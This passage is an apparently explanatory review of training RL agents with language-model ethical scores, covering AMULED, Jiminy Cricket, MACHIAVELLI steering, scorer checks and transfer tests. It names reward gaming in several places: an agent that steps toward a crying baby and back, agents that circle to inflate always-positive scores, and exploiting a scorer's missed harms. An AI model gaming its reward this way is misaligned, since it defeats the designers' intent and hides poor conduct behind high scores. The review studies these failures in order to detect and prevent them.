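At $\lambda = 0.5$, the rare move becomes five times as likely but still happens only once in 200 visits. AMULED's scores lie between 0 and 1, so at that setting they can multiply the odds of one move against another by at most $e^2$, or about 7.4. The 0.75 in the bottom row is also optimistic, because the robot would initially try the move only once in a thousand visits.

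A designer can anticipate this by checking the base policy's probabilities in the situations where its behavior needs to change. If the better action has a very low probability there, the designer can lower $\lambda$ or stop the first training before that probability falls so far. Dubey and colleagues do not state the value of $\lambda$ they used, so another team would have to search for one.

### What AMULED's agents learned

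Dubey and colleagues compared four agents on each task. The initial training produced the base policy and an agent whose reward included hand-written ethical terms from the start. The other two were copies of the base policy, one fine-tuned on AMULED's scores and the other on simulated human feedback generated by programmed rules.

| Agent | Finding Milk | Driving and Rescuing |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | Fastest route, whatever happens to the babies | Avoids collisions well, makes no effort to rescue |
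| Hand-written rewards | Best treatment of the babies | More rescues than AMULED, but excessive collisions and lane changes |
| Programmed "human" feedback | Worse than AMULED | About 10 rescues and about 4 collisions |
| AMULED | Nearly perfect with the babies, but not always an ideal route | More rescues than with programmed feedback, more collisions than the base policy |

The hand-written reward had an advantage in Finding Milk because it rewarded and penalised the same events that Dubey and colleagues used to judge the agents. AMULED's agent did nearly as well without anyone having to set a value for each event, which is a good result for the method on a small task.

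In the driving task, the hand-written terms gave 400 for each rescue and 20 for each step in which the car kept its lane. Swerving out and back loses 40 in lane-keeping reward, so one rescue offsets ten swerves, and the agent's frequent lane changes are unsurprising. Dubey and colleagues describe these numbers as one way of defining the reward, and a smaller rescue bonus might have balanced the two goals better. The result shows that weights are hard to choose by hand, but not that AMULED would beat a carefully adjusted hand-written reward.

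Both tuned agents collided more often than the base policy, so rescuing grandmothers made them somewhat worse at the primary goal. The agent with programmed feedback also rescued fewer grandmothers than the programmed policies that supplied its feedback. The KL penalty could explain this, because it pulls the agent towards a base policy that ignores grandmothers.

Dubey and colleagues also fine-tuned agents on the answers from one moral theory at a time. In Finding Milk, the care ethics agent behaved most like the ideal, and AMULED's merged agent resembled it. When they told the language model only to behave "as a moral agent", without naming any theory, the resulting agent woke more sleeping babies and soothed fewer crying ones. The descriptions of the theories therefore seem to help, although this might be because they make the model reason more carefully about the babies, regardless of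 the theories' moral content.

The choice of language model made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini did better overall than Mistral NeMo and two sizes of Llama 3.1, so Dubey and colleagues used it for their main results. The larger Llama model, with 70 billion parameters, did well on the road and treated the babies fairly well on average, but its robot did not reliably reach the milk. Because the main results use the same two tasks and measures as this comparison, they probably overstate the method's performance a little.

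More training cannot correct GPT-4o-mini's spatial errors, such as needlessly sending the robot through a sleeping baby's cell. Dubey and colleagues set the model's temperature to 0, which makes its answers nearly the same every time, so the robot receives the same wrong score on each visit, which reinforces the mistake. They add that language models lack long-term planning, so a well-crafted reward works better on spatial tasks with distant goals.

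### Losing the task

Tuning can make an agent forget how to do its job. Possible signs are that it reaches the milk less often, takes more moves or has more collisions than the frozen base policy in the same situations. But a car that swerves to rescue someone may also run a higher risk of collision, even if it has lost no driving skill. To tell the two causes apart, the designer can test the tuned car on roads with no grandmothers to rescue. Extra collisions there can't result from rescues, so they suggest lost skill.

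Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, identified one way this happens. A tuned agent gets worse in situations it does not visit early in the fine-tuning, even if it handled them well before. In the game NetHack, techniques for retaining old skills helped raise the best score for a neural network from 5,000 to more than 10,000 points. The same could happen to the milk robot if it spent its first tuning episodes among the babies near the start. The changes to its network could spoil its behaviour near the milk, and the KL penalty would not reflect the damage, because it applies only in situations the robot visits.

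Researchers have recently disputed how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small network to recognise digits and clothes, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. The divergence from the original network, measured on the digits, accounted for 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothes. Measures of how far the network's weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting.

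Later studies found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.52, meaning that divergence accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. They trained one small model on general-knowledge questions in two ways, and it forgot slightly more with a divergence of 3.0 than with 9.2. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), forgetting rose with divergence on one dataset but often fell on another. Each of those correlations comes from only six data points, so they are weak evidence on their own.

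Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a convincing explanation for the conflict. Forgetting depends on how far the policy has moved in the situations of the old task, but the usual penalty measures movement in the situations of the new one. The new measure can stand in for the old only when the two sets of situations are similar. Luo and colleagues proved that the loss on the old task is at most

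$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $B$ is the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per step in the old task's situations. With 14 steps and an average divergence of 0.01, the loss cannot exceed 26% of the gap. With a divergence of 0.3, the formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing.

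AMULED is a fairly favourable case by this standard, because the robot is fine-tuned on the ethical score in the same room where it learned to fetch milk. The situations it meets in the two stages start to differ only as it takes more detours. Fine-tuning on purpose-built moral scenarios would be riskier, because a low divergence on those scenarios would be little evidence of how the agent now does its original task.

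Penalising divergence may not prevent forgetting, even where divergence predicts it. Chen and colleagues trained language models by reinforcement learning with and without a KL penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting in nearly all cases. They attribute the low forgetting in both versions to training on the models' own outputs. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty slowed learning of the new task without reducing forgetting. In *Towards Continual Learning* (2026), which tuned a model on worked examples instead of rewards, a weak penalty had almost no effect on forgetting, and a stronger one could reduce new learning without restoring the old skills.

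These experiments all used language or vision-language models, and most tested old skills unrelated to the new task. In AMULED, the task and ethical goals conflict over the same moves, so the penalty has a more direct effect. Relying on the penalty alone still seems unwise. A designer who has the task reward can keep it in the total during the ethics stage, but must then choose weights again. Another option is replay, in which the agent continues to train on some of its earlier successes. When Shen and colleagues replayed old solutions to models that were learning from recorded answers, forgetting fell in all six of their settings.

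Shen and colleagues also show why an average success rate can hide forgetting. For each problem, they compared a model's current success rate with its best so far. In one set of coding problems, the model's best rates averaged 41.8 percentage points above its starting rates, but it had lost 12.4 of those points by the end. The average success rate showed only the net gain of 29.4 points. A designer could make the same comparison for each starting position in the room or each traffic pattern on the road.

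Task training after the ethics stage can also weaken ethical conduct. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that language models were less safe and less helpful the further they moved from their starting point during later training on mathematics, though larger models degraded less.

### Gaming the score

An agent can also earn a high ethical score without behaving well. The language model scores each of the milk robot's moves, and a move towards a crying baby will usually score high. The robot could repeatedly step towards the baby and back again, earning a high score for each approach. It might never enter the baby's cell, because soothing the baby would end its chance to earn those scores.

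Rewards for approaching a goal have caused this problem before. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cites an agent from 1998 that was learning to ride a bicycle and rode in circles to collect reward. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward.

The designer can tell that the agent is gaming the ethical score when its average score keeps rising but the counts of babies soothed and woken stop improving or get worse. The detector used to measure the base policy can also count these events. Watching recordings of the highest-scoring trips helps too, since exploits tend to appear there first. Shenfeld and colleagues mention that developers of language models use KL penalties partly to prevent such exploits. The penalties help because an exploit is usually something the base policy would rarely do. A smaller $\lambda$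 makes it easier for the agent to overcome bad habits, but it also weakens the penalty on exploits.

Dubey and colleagues report no gaming. Their event counts give some reassurance, since the tuned robot did soothe babies and leave others asleep.

### Dawdling

AMULED's ethical scores are never negative and stop when the trip ends, so each extra move can add to the total. If a good move scores about 0.9, a trip of 14 good moves totals about 12.6 before discounting, and a trip of 30 totals about 27. The language model's instruction to find the milk quickly does not fix this, because a move in the wrong direction gets a low score instead of a negative one, and the move back can get a high score again.

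The theorem about potential-based shaping explains what is missing. Each safe reward $F_t$ is the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one, so over a trip of $T$ steps nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential must also be zero wherever an episode ends, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. The total shaping reward is then $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every completed trip, regardless of length, so the agent gains nothing by circling. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the classical guarantee assumes the potential stays fixed during training.

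A steady bonus can satisfy these conditions only if the last move earns a much larger one. If the milk's cell has a potential of 0 and every other cell has a potential of $-c$, the move that reaches the milk earns $c$ and every other move earns $(1-\gamma)c$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a bonus of 0.9 per move, $c$ is 90. In AMULED, the last move earns at most 1, like any other, so nothing makes up for the scores the robot gives up by finishing.

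The theorem shows that the scores do not rule out dawdling, so we can infer only that AMULED's robot may dawdle. Dubey and colleagues do not report that it does, and they attribute its imperfect routes to the language model's spatial errors.

The problem also occurs in imitation learning, where an agent earns a learned score for acting like an expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the expert moves from a start to a midpoint and then to a goal. The learned score is about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second and zero for going back. At a discount of 0.99, the expert's route earns 0.77. Going back once and repeating the first move before continuing to the goal earns 1.06, so the agent scores higher by not copying the expert.

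Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) tested this on grid tasks with PPO in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. Agents with an always-positive score reached the goal in 3% of trials in an empty room and in none on four other tasks. Their episodes ran to the time limit. Agents given a constant penalty on every step solved the empty room every time, even though the penalty contained no information about the expert.

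Unlike these agents, AMULED's robot starts with a policy that already reaches the milk and has a KL penalty that discourages circling. If moves have predictable results and we ignore discounting, the single-choice formula extends to whole trips, so a trip's tuned probability is proportional to its base probability times $e^{\text{total score}/\lambda}$. Suppose the base policy steps away from the milk and back with probability 0.01, and the two moves score 0.1 and 0.9. Each extra loop then multiplies this product by $0.01\,e^{1/\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is below about 0.22, this factor exceeds 1, so longer trips become more likely than shorter ones and the robot circles until time runs out.

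The designer needs a $\lambda$ of about 0.17 to raise a better move from a probability of 0.01 to 0.5 when the score gap is 0.8. In this example, a penalty weak enough to let fine-tuning overcome a firm habit is too weak to prevent circling, so adjusting $\lambda$ alone cannot solve both problems.

A better remedy is to subtract the highest score available in each situation from every score in that situation, so 0.9 and 0.1 become 0 and −0.8. For a single decision, the same move still scores best, but extra moves can no longer add to the total. This works for Finding Milk because reaching the milk is the only success and the natural end of the trip. It could backfire where failure also ends the episode, since the agent might fail on purpose to avoid further penalties. In one of Jena and colleagues' tasks, opening any of four doors ended the episode, and agents given a constant penalty headed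 for the nearest door instead of the red one they were meant to open.

The designer can easily detect dawdling by recording the length of each trip as well as its score. When an agent dawdles, its total score rises with the number of moves, while its average score per move stays flat or falls. Dawdling cannot occur in Driving and Rescuing, because every drive lasts 300 steps whatever the agent does.

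## Using the same ethical layer on a new task

Suppose the designer of the milk robot also has a robot that delivers medicine in a hospital. The hospital robot needs its own base policy and fine-tuning, but the designer wants to reuse the ethical layer. That layer then has to give sound scores in situations that nobody anticipated when building it.

### Two tasks and no third

Dubey and colleagues base their claim of strong generalisation on two tasks, Finding Milk and Driving and Rescuing. They write that AMULED works "without domain-specific adjustments" and could extend to fields such as healthcare triage through "simple prompt and environment tweaks". But they gave each task its own description and fine-tuning, and did not test the finished layer on a held-out third task.

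In hospital triage, somebody would have to decide whether the prompt mentions each patient's age, pain, waiting time and chance of survival. Facts left out of the prompt cannot affect the language model's output, so these choices would settle part of the ethical question before the layer scored anything. Triage is an odd example, though, because Dubey and colleagues recommend AMULED for routine, low-stakes work and call for rigorous testing before any high-stakes use.

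Success on one task was also a poor guide to success on the other, since the larger Llama model judged well in the road task but not in the milk task. A fair test on a held-out task would have to fix in advance both the layer and the rules for describing a situation, and have someone other than the designers apply those rules. Studies with text games come closer to this, because the games already describe their situations and actions in words. A scorer that reads text can move from one game to the next without a new program to translate numbers into sentences.

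### A morality model in 25 adventure games

An early attempt, *Training Value-Aligned Reinforcement Learning Agents Using a Normative Prior* (2021), used a language-model classifier to steer agents in three small text worlds built for the purpose. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used 25 commercial adventure games from the publisher Infocom, with 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects in total. Students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every passage where the player could act well or badly. Each label records whether the act is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale from 1 to 3, where attempted theft is a 1, theft is a 2 and murder is a 3.

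Hendrycks and colleagues intended these labels for evaluation and used them to steer agents only as a comparison. Their main scorer was a separate language model trained on short written scenarios about everyday right and wrong. It was not trained on any of the games, so the study tests whether a scorer works on tasks outside its training.

In each game, they trained a new agent to estimate the value $Q(c,a)$, the future reward it can expect from taking action $a$ in context $c$. The scorer lowers the value of any action it rates as immoral:

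$$Q'(c,a) = Q(c,a) - p\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(a) > \tau\big]$$

Here $f(a)$ is the immorality score and $\tau$ is a threshold. The term $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the score exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. The penalty $p$ was 10, large enough to amount to a ban. If robbing a traveller has a value of 4 and talking to him has a value of 1.5, the penalty lowers the value of robbery to −6, so the agent talks.

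The table gives the average results. Immorality is the total severity of the harm an agent did to others in one episode, and completion is the share of the remaining game score that it earned.

| Player | Immorality | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 2.75 | 0.88% |
| Agent trained on game reward alone | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Same agent with the morality model | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Same agent with the games' true labels | 0.13 | 3.52% |
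| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

The morality model reduced immorality by 39% and left progress almost unchanged. Hendrycks and colleagues report a 64% reduction and an improvement in 23 games, but their tables show 39% and 22 games. Two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, account for about half of the reduction. Without them, it is about 26%.

The steady progress is less impressive because the agents earned less than 4% of the available score and had few points to lose. Human experts finished the games but did far more harm, and 17.2% of the rewarded actions in their walkthroughs were immoral. A more capable agent would probably have to choose between winning and behaving well much more often.

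The same penalty almost eliminated immoral acts when it used the games' true labels instead of the morality model's judgments. The penalty therefore worked, and the morality model was the weak part. The model was right on only 63.4% of a hard set of test questions. Its input was also limited to the action, written as "I" followed by the command. Taking a lamp is theft if the lamp belongs to someone else, but the model received no information about the owner.

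Hendrycks and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each flagged action. Immorality fell only to 2.15, and to 1.26 when they used the true labels. Part of the difference may come from the size of the penalties, since 0.5 is much weaker than a ban. They point out that a reward has the basic advantage that it can take account of what happened after the action. In the lamp example, this would help if the owner came running.

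A later paper, *Aligning to Social Norms and Values in Interactive Narratives* (2022), adds a broad study in which people checked the games' moral labels. It also describes an agent that uses a model of social norms to restrict its choices before it starts learning a task.

### MACHIAVELLI and its artificial conscience

Pan and colleagues published a larger benchmark, MACHIAVELLI, in 2023. According to Mujtaba and colleagues, it contains 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the agent picks from a list of actions. In one scene, the player stands over a wounded man and can either snap his neck or take his supplies and leave him alive.

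The labels cover three kinds of conduct. Ethical violations include killing, stealing, deception and ten others. Disutility means making other characters worse off. Power-seeking covers gains in physical power, money, social influence and influence over others' well-being. An act can have several labels; a killing, for example, also counts as physical harm.

The benchmark's "artificial conscience" works much like the morality model in Jiminy Cricket. A language model predicts immorality, disutility and power-seeking for each action. While the agent learns the game, its estimated value for an action falls by a set amount for each harm predicted above a threshold. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024) cite results from text games as evidence that it can. They hold that values serve to rank options, and a conscience model does rank them. But a designer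 who wants to reuse the model also needs to know whether it ranks options well when the story changes.

### Steering without retraining

Mujtaba and colleagues tested this in November 2025. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of harm on one set of games, then used the classifiers unchanged in ten others. An agent learned each of the ten games with no ethical signal at all. When it played, the classifier for one harm, such as killing, converted its raw scores $C(a)$ into probabilities:

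$$P_{\text{scorer}}(a) = \frac{e^{-C(a)}}{\sum_b e^{-C(b)}}$$

The system then mixed these with the agent's own probabilities, giving the scorer a weight of $\alpha$ and the agent a weight of $1-\alpha$.

Suppose the killing classifier scores snapping the wounded man's neck at 3 and leaving him alive at −3. The scorer's probability for the killing is then about 0.002. If the agent's own probability is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the mixture still gives the killing a probability of 0.45. At this setting, mixing can at most halve the agent's probability of an action, however low the scorer's own probability for it, whereas the penalty in Jiminy Cricket could rule an action out.

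The next table shows the results averaged over the ten games. Points are a percentage of those available, while violations and power-seeking are scaled so that random play scores 100.

| Agent | Points | All violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained on game reward | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with the artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
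| Steered, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 0.8$ | 13.0 | 96 | 90 |
| Steered, $\alpha = 1$ | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |

Learning to win made the agents much less ethical than random play, because the games often reward misconduct. Steering reversed this but also greatly lowered their scores. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the agent committed about as many violations as random play and lost nearly half its points. At $\alpha = 1$, the classifiers alone determined every action, and the agent scored no better than a random player.

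The fairest comparison is between agents with similar numbers of violations. The conscience-trained agent and the steered agent at $\alpha = 0.2$ both had 106 violations, but the conscience-trained agent earned 27.7 points and the steered agent earned 19.2. On these totals, training with a conscience preserved far more of the agent's skill. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method aligns agents better than earlier training methods. This is true of the lowest violation counts, but the conclusion leaves out the points lost in reaching them.

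A drop in skill could also explain part of the ethical gain. An agent that makes more random moves should become less effective at whatever the game rewards, including violence. A useful control would mix the trained agent with random play at the same values of $\alpha$. If total violations fell as much in this control, the drop could not be attributed to the classifiers.

The results for individual harms are better evidence that the classifiers work in unfamiliar games. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered fully against killing, killings fell to 50, on a scale where random play scores 100. Deception fell to 65 when they steered against it, and intending harm fell to 47 when they steered against that. All ten targeted harms fell below 100, which random moves alone cannot explain. Unfair treatment fell the least, to 90, and also had the least accurate classifier.

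### One harm at a time

No single steered agent achieved all these low figures. Each steered agent had one target, and the total for "all violations" is an average over agents with different targets. The artificial conscience discouraged many harms in the same agent, so comparing its 102 for killing with the steered agent's 50 compares an agent discouraged from many harms with an agent that had only one target.

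Steering against every harm at once would be harder, because the method averages the classifiers' probabilities. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions, one of which is a killing. The killing classifier gives that action a probability of almost 0, while nine classifiers for other harms give each action 0.5. The average for the killing is then 0.45, so even with $\alpha = 1$ the agent would kill 45% of the time. Averaging weakens the killing classifier's influence, much as AMULED's formula weakens that of a strong minority view.

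A designer could instead take the most serious warning for each action, or ban any action that a classifier flags with high confidence. When Mujtaba and colleagues minimised pairs of harms with equal weights, total violations fell, but results for the first harm in a pair varied widely.

Some harms also trade off against each other. Steering that reduced killing tended to reduce physical harm and power-seeking too, but it often increased deception and spying. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that lying is a milder alternative to violence in the games. An agent that deceives a guard instead of killing him may well be an improvement, but a designer who counts only killings would miss the increase in deception.

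### The case for steering

Mujtaba and colleagues argue that retraining is slow and expensive, and that ethical priorities differ between cultures and applications. A designer who trains an agent on a fixed set of values has to train it again when those values change. With steering, the designer can change the target or adjust $\alpha$ immediately and use the same classifiers with many agents. The classifiers are also small enough to run at every move.

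The same flexibility lets an operator undo ethical training. Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents trained with the artificial conscience towards harm. With $\alpha$ at 0.8, killings rose from 102 to 163, about the level of the agent trained on reward alone. They present this as a way to correct mistaken training. Anyone who controls the scorer could also use it to make an agent more harmful, so a deployed system would need some protection against tampering.

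Steering barely reduced total violations in an agent that already had an artificial conscience. At $\alpha = 0.2$, they fell from 106 to 104, while points fell from 27.7 to 18.3. When steering targeted killings, they fell to 90, so the combination may be worthwhile for reducing one especially serious harm.

### What the scorer needs to read

To reuse a scorer on a new task, the designer must first supply input in the form it accepts. The classifiers in the MACHIAVELLI games read the scene and the proposed action together, while AMULED's language model takes a written situation and a numbered list of moves. The hospital robot's inputs are sensor readings and its actions are motor commands, so its designer must write a program that turns both into sentences.

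The descriptions should include who is nearby, what each action would physically do, and any other facts a conscientious person would want to know. For example, "move left, into the path of a patient on crutches" is a more useful action label than "move left", but "move left and endanger a patient" already contains the ethical judgment the scorer is supposed to make. The designer can test how much the scorer depends on stated consequences by removing them from some descriptions and comparing the scores.

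The program's mistakes will look like ethical mistakes. If it reports the wrong side for the patient, even a sensible scorer will recommend hitting the patient. People should therefore check a sample of the descriptions against recordings before they judge any scores.

### Checking the scorer before use

The classifiers for MACHIAVELLI show why accuracy alone is not enough to judge a classifier. The killing classifier was 92.5% accurate and caught 94% of killings, but its F1 score, which also penalises false alarms, was only 0.203. Together, these figures imply that about 11% of its alarms were correct. For unfair treatment, about 1% of alarms were correct. Mujtaba and colleagues accept the false alarms because missing a real violation is riskier. That is reasonable in the games, but a hospital robot that treated most harmless movements as dangerous would often fail to deliver medicine.

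The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common the harm is. If a classifier catches 94% of killings and wrongly flags 7% of harmless actions, about 12% of its alarms are correct when one action in 100 is a killing, and about 60% are correct when one in ten is. A designer therefore cannot assume that the same classifier's alarms will be as reliable on a new task as they were on the old one.

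A random sample will contain few examples of rare harms. If one action in 100 is a killing, a sample of 300 actions would include about three. The designer should therefore add more harmful cases and have people label them without seeing the scores. Even if the scorer misses none of 30 harmful cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. To rule out a miss rate above 1%, the designer would need roughly 300 harmful cases with no misses.

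The most detailed procedure for these checks comes from a chatbot safety paper, *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026). It studies Jev, a commercial model that gives the probability that a chatbot's answer is harmful. The study first compared Jev's verdicts with human labels, counting misses and false alarms separately. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers but never confidently flagged a harmless one, which is the opposite of the killing classifier's pattern of errors. An agent can exploit misses by moving towards harm that the scorer does not detect.

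During training, two other models judged the chatbot's answers but had no influence on its reward. When the reward was Jev's probability, the harm that Jev missed fell in all 11 runs, as measured by the main reference model. When the probability was rounded to 0 or 1, the missed harm rose in both runs. Rounding also gave every answer the same reward in 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, so the chatbot learned nothing from those groups.

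Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, got better results with a threshold than with the raw score. In the games, the threshold determined which actions to discourage and kept small errors in the raw score from affecting every choice. In the chatbot study, the score was itself the reward, so the chatbot could learn from small differences in it. A scorer may therefore need a different form when it is reused for tuning instead of steering.

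Finally, two people read 200 answers from late in training. More models would not have replaced them, because even the strongest models that Lee, Moon and colleagues tried caught at most one of the ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. The people's agreement was weak, with a kappa of 0.21, so they were not a perfect standard either.

Lee and colleagues advise repeating the offline checks and the monitored training whenever the scorer's version changes, and repeating everything after switching to a different scorer. They did not study a change of task, but repeating everything seems wise there too, because the descriptions, the actions and the frequency of harm all change at once. Rescoring 4,324 answers with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents, so the offline part can be cheap.

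Even after these checks, averages on the new task can hide poor behavior in some episodes. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, two agents had matched average task scores, but in their worst tenth of episodes one averaged 1.04 violations and the other 2.20.

### A test bed for moving a scorer

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) offers 98 small environments, all variations on the trolley problem, that would suit a test of reuse. Each environment gives the agent a reward for reaching its goal and separately reports events such as pushing someone. A designer could develop a scorer on some of the environments and try it unchanged on the rest.

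The benchmark also shows that a scorer can transfer well and still be wrong for its new users. In one scenario, doing nothing lets five people die, flipping a switch leads to three deaths, and pushing a bystander onto the track leads to one. Rosen and colleagues rank the moral norms and give the higher one 200 times the weight of the lower. If avoiding personal violence comes first, the switch scores 0.997 out of 1 and the push 0.004. If minimising deaths comes first, the push scores 0.80 and the switch 0.40. The facts are the same under both rankings, so the designer has to ask the people affected by the new task which ranking they want.

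These environments are better suited to finding failures than to proving broad reuse. A scorer that handles all 98 may still work only on trolley problems, and the norms it must satisfy come from the designer rather than a survey of the public.

### When to tune and when to steer

Steering makes sense when the designer cannot retrain the agent, when the values are likely to change, or when the harm is visible in the next action, such as snapping a man's neck. It also suits a trial run, because the designer can inspect the scorer's mistakes and switch the scorer off. Fine-tuning on the same scores would build those mistakes into the policy.

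Tuning is a better choice than steering when good conduct takes planning, because steering changes only the next move. It also suits a scorer that is too slow or expensive to run while the agent is acting. AMULED collects five answers per situation, which would mean 1,500 queries in a single 300-step drive.

The MACHIAVELLI results favour training over steering where task performance matters, since the conscience-trained agent kept most of its points. But that agent was trained with the conscience from the start. None of these studies fine-tuned a finished game-playing agent on the classifiers' scores and compared it with a steered copy. The classifiers and agents already exist, so this experiment would take fairly little work, and designers would learn much more from it about whether to train or steer than they would from another steered agent.

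## Testing whether behaviour changes outside the training situations

After an AMULED-style ethics stage, the agent acts without the ethical layer, so the layer's scorer can't correct it in a new situation. Its behaviour there depends on what the tuning changed in its network. To test that behaviour, researchers freeze the tuned policy, leave the scorer out and put the agent in situations that differ from training.

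The easiest tests use unseen examples of the same kind as the training situations, such as a familiar room with the babies in new places. Harder tests change the rules of the game, still harder ones change the format in which the game is presented, and the hardest give the agent realistic work. AMULED's milk robot can take only the easiest tests because its network's input is limited to eight numbers. Most of the evidence comes from language-model agents, which can attempt almost any task because they take text as input.

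### Unseen dilemmas from the same collection

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tuned a four-billion-parameter language model to follow one of three moral frameworks: utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics. They used 680 dilemmas from an existing collection, each with two options on which people had disagreed. In one, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the option that each framework favours. For the soldier, it labelled killing as the utilitarian option and refusing as the option favoured by the other two frameworks.

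An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the frameworks disagreed, trained on the first 119 and tested on the last 50. The model earned 3 points for choosing its framework's option, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It could earn up to 2 more for using words associated with the framework. The test prompt did not mention any framework.

On the test dilemmas, the utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological score rose from 0.207 to 0.657. Training on virtue ethics brought no gain. The model already favoured virtue ethics, with a score of 0.586.

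These scores are not shares of dilemmas. An and Du first calculate $s_f$, which is roughly the share of dilemmas in which the model picks the option that framework $f$ favours. They then convert the three shares with a softmax:

$$\text{score}_f = \frac{e^{s_f/\tau}}{\sum_{g} e^{s_g/\tau}}$$

A lower temperature $\tau$ exaggerates the differences between the shares, and An and Du do not give its value. If $\tau$ was 0.1, a model that picked the utilitarian option in 75% of the dilemmas, the deontological option in 33% and the virtue option in 37% would score 0.964. The shares add up to more than 100% because two frameworks often favour the same option. If $\tau$ was 0.2, shares of 95%, 11% and 19% would give the same score. The published figure is therefore consistent with either a moderate preference for the utilitarian option or a nearly complete one. The temperature cannot have been 1,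 because the highest possible score would then be 0.58.

An and Du also report the best score that each model reached on the test dilemmas at any point in training. The deontological score peaked halfway through and then declined, so a designer who had to decide when to stop training without seeing the test results would probably have ended up with a lower score. Since Claude wrote the labels, the test measures agreement with Claude's reading of each framework.

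An and Du's test dilemmas come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, although they call the test out-of-distribution. The test shows that a small model can learn a fairly consistent preference from 119 examples and apply it to similar dilemmas. The collision study with two human raters also tested its agent only on unseen scenarios of the kind used in training.

### From one game to four others

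Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, changed the game itself. They tuned Gemma2-2b-it, an open model with two billion parameters, to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the agent's points first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
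| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a player more in any single round, whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The model received a prompt containing the payoffs, the previous round's moves and a request for the move that would earn the most points. The prompt labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and did not name the game, to keep the model from repeating what it had read about the prisoner's dilemma.

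Tennant and colleagues wrote the moral rewards as formulas, so the agents learned from neither human feedback nor a language model's judgements. The deontological reward was −3 when the agent defected against a player who had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' points. For comparison, a selfish agent earned only its own points, and a mixed agent earned its own points minus the deontological penalty. Every agent lost 6 for an answer that was not one of the two moves. The main opponent was a program that copied the agent's previous move.

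Over 1,000 training episodes, the selfish agent learned to defect. The deontological agent learned to avoid defecting against a cooperator nearly 100% of the time, and the utilitarian agent learned mutual cooperation. The results are averages over five runs and exclude occasional runs in which the model never produced a permitted move.

Two more agents trained on their own points for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward alone for another 500, which is very close to a separate ethics stage. Both unlearned part of the selfish strategy. During training they became less cooperative than the agents with moral rewards throughout, which had twice as many moral episodes, but they played similarly in later tests. Comparing these two agents with the mixed agent, which had its ethics built in from the start, is almost a comparison between a separate stage and built-in ethics. However, the mixed agent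 kept earning its own points until the end, so timing was not the only difference.

Tennant and colleagues then tested the agents on four other games without further training. The games differ in which moves give the two players the highest total:

| Game | Total if both cooperate | Total if one defects | Total if both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (training) | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 3 | 2 |
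| Chicken | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Defective Coordination | 2 | 0 | 8 |

In these tests, the moves had new names, "action3" and "action4", and the opponent played at random. The deontological agent kept to its rule in all five games. It almost never defected after the opponent cooperated and mostly defected after the opponent defected, so it was responding to the opponent's last move.

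The utilitarian agent almost always cooperated in every game. In Defective Coordination, this is the wrong choice for an agent meant to maximise the total payoff. If the opponent cooperates half the time, cooperating gives an average total of 1 and defecting gives 4.

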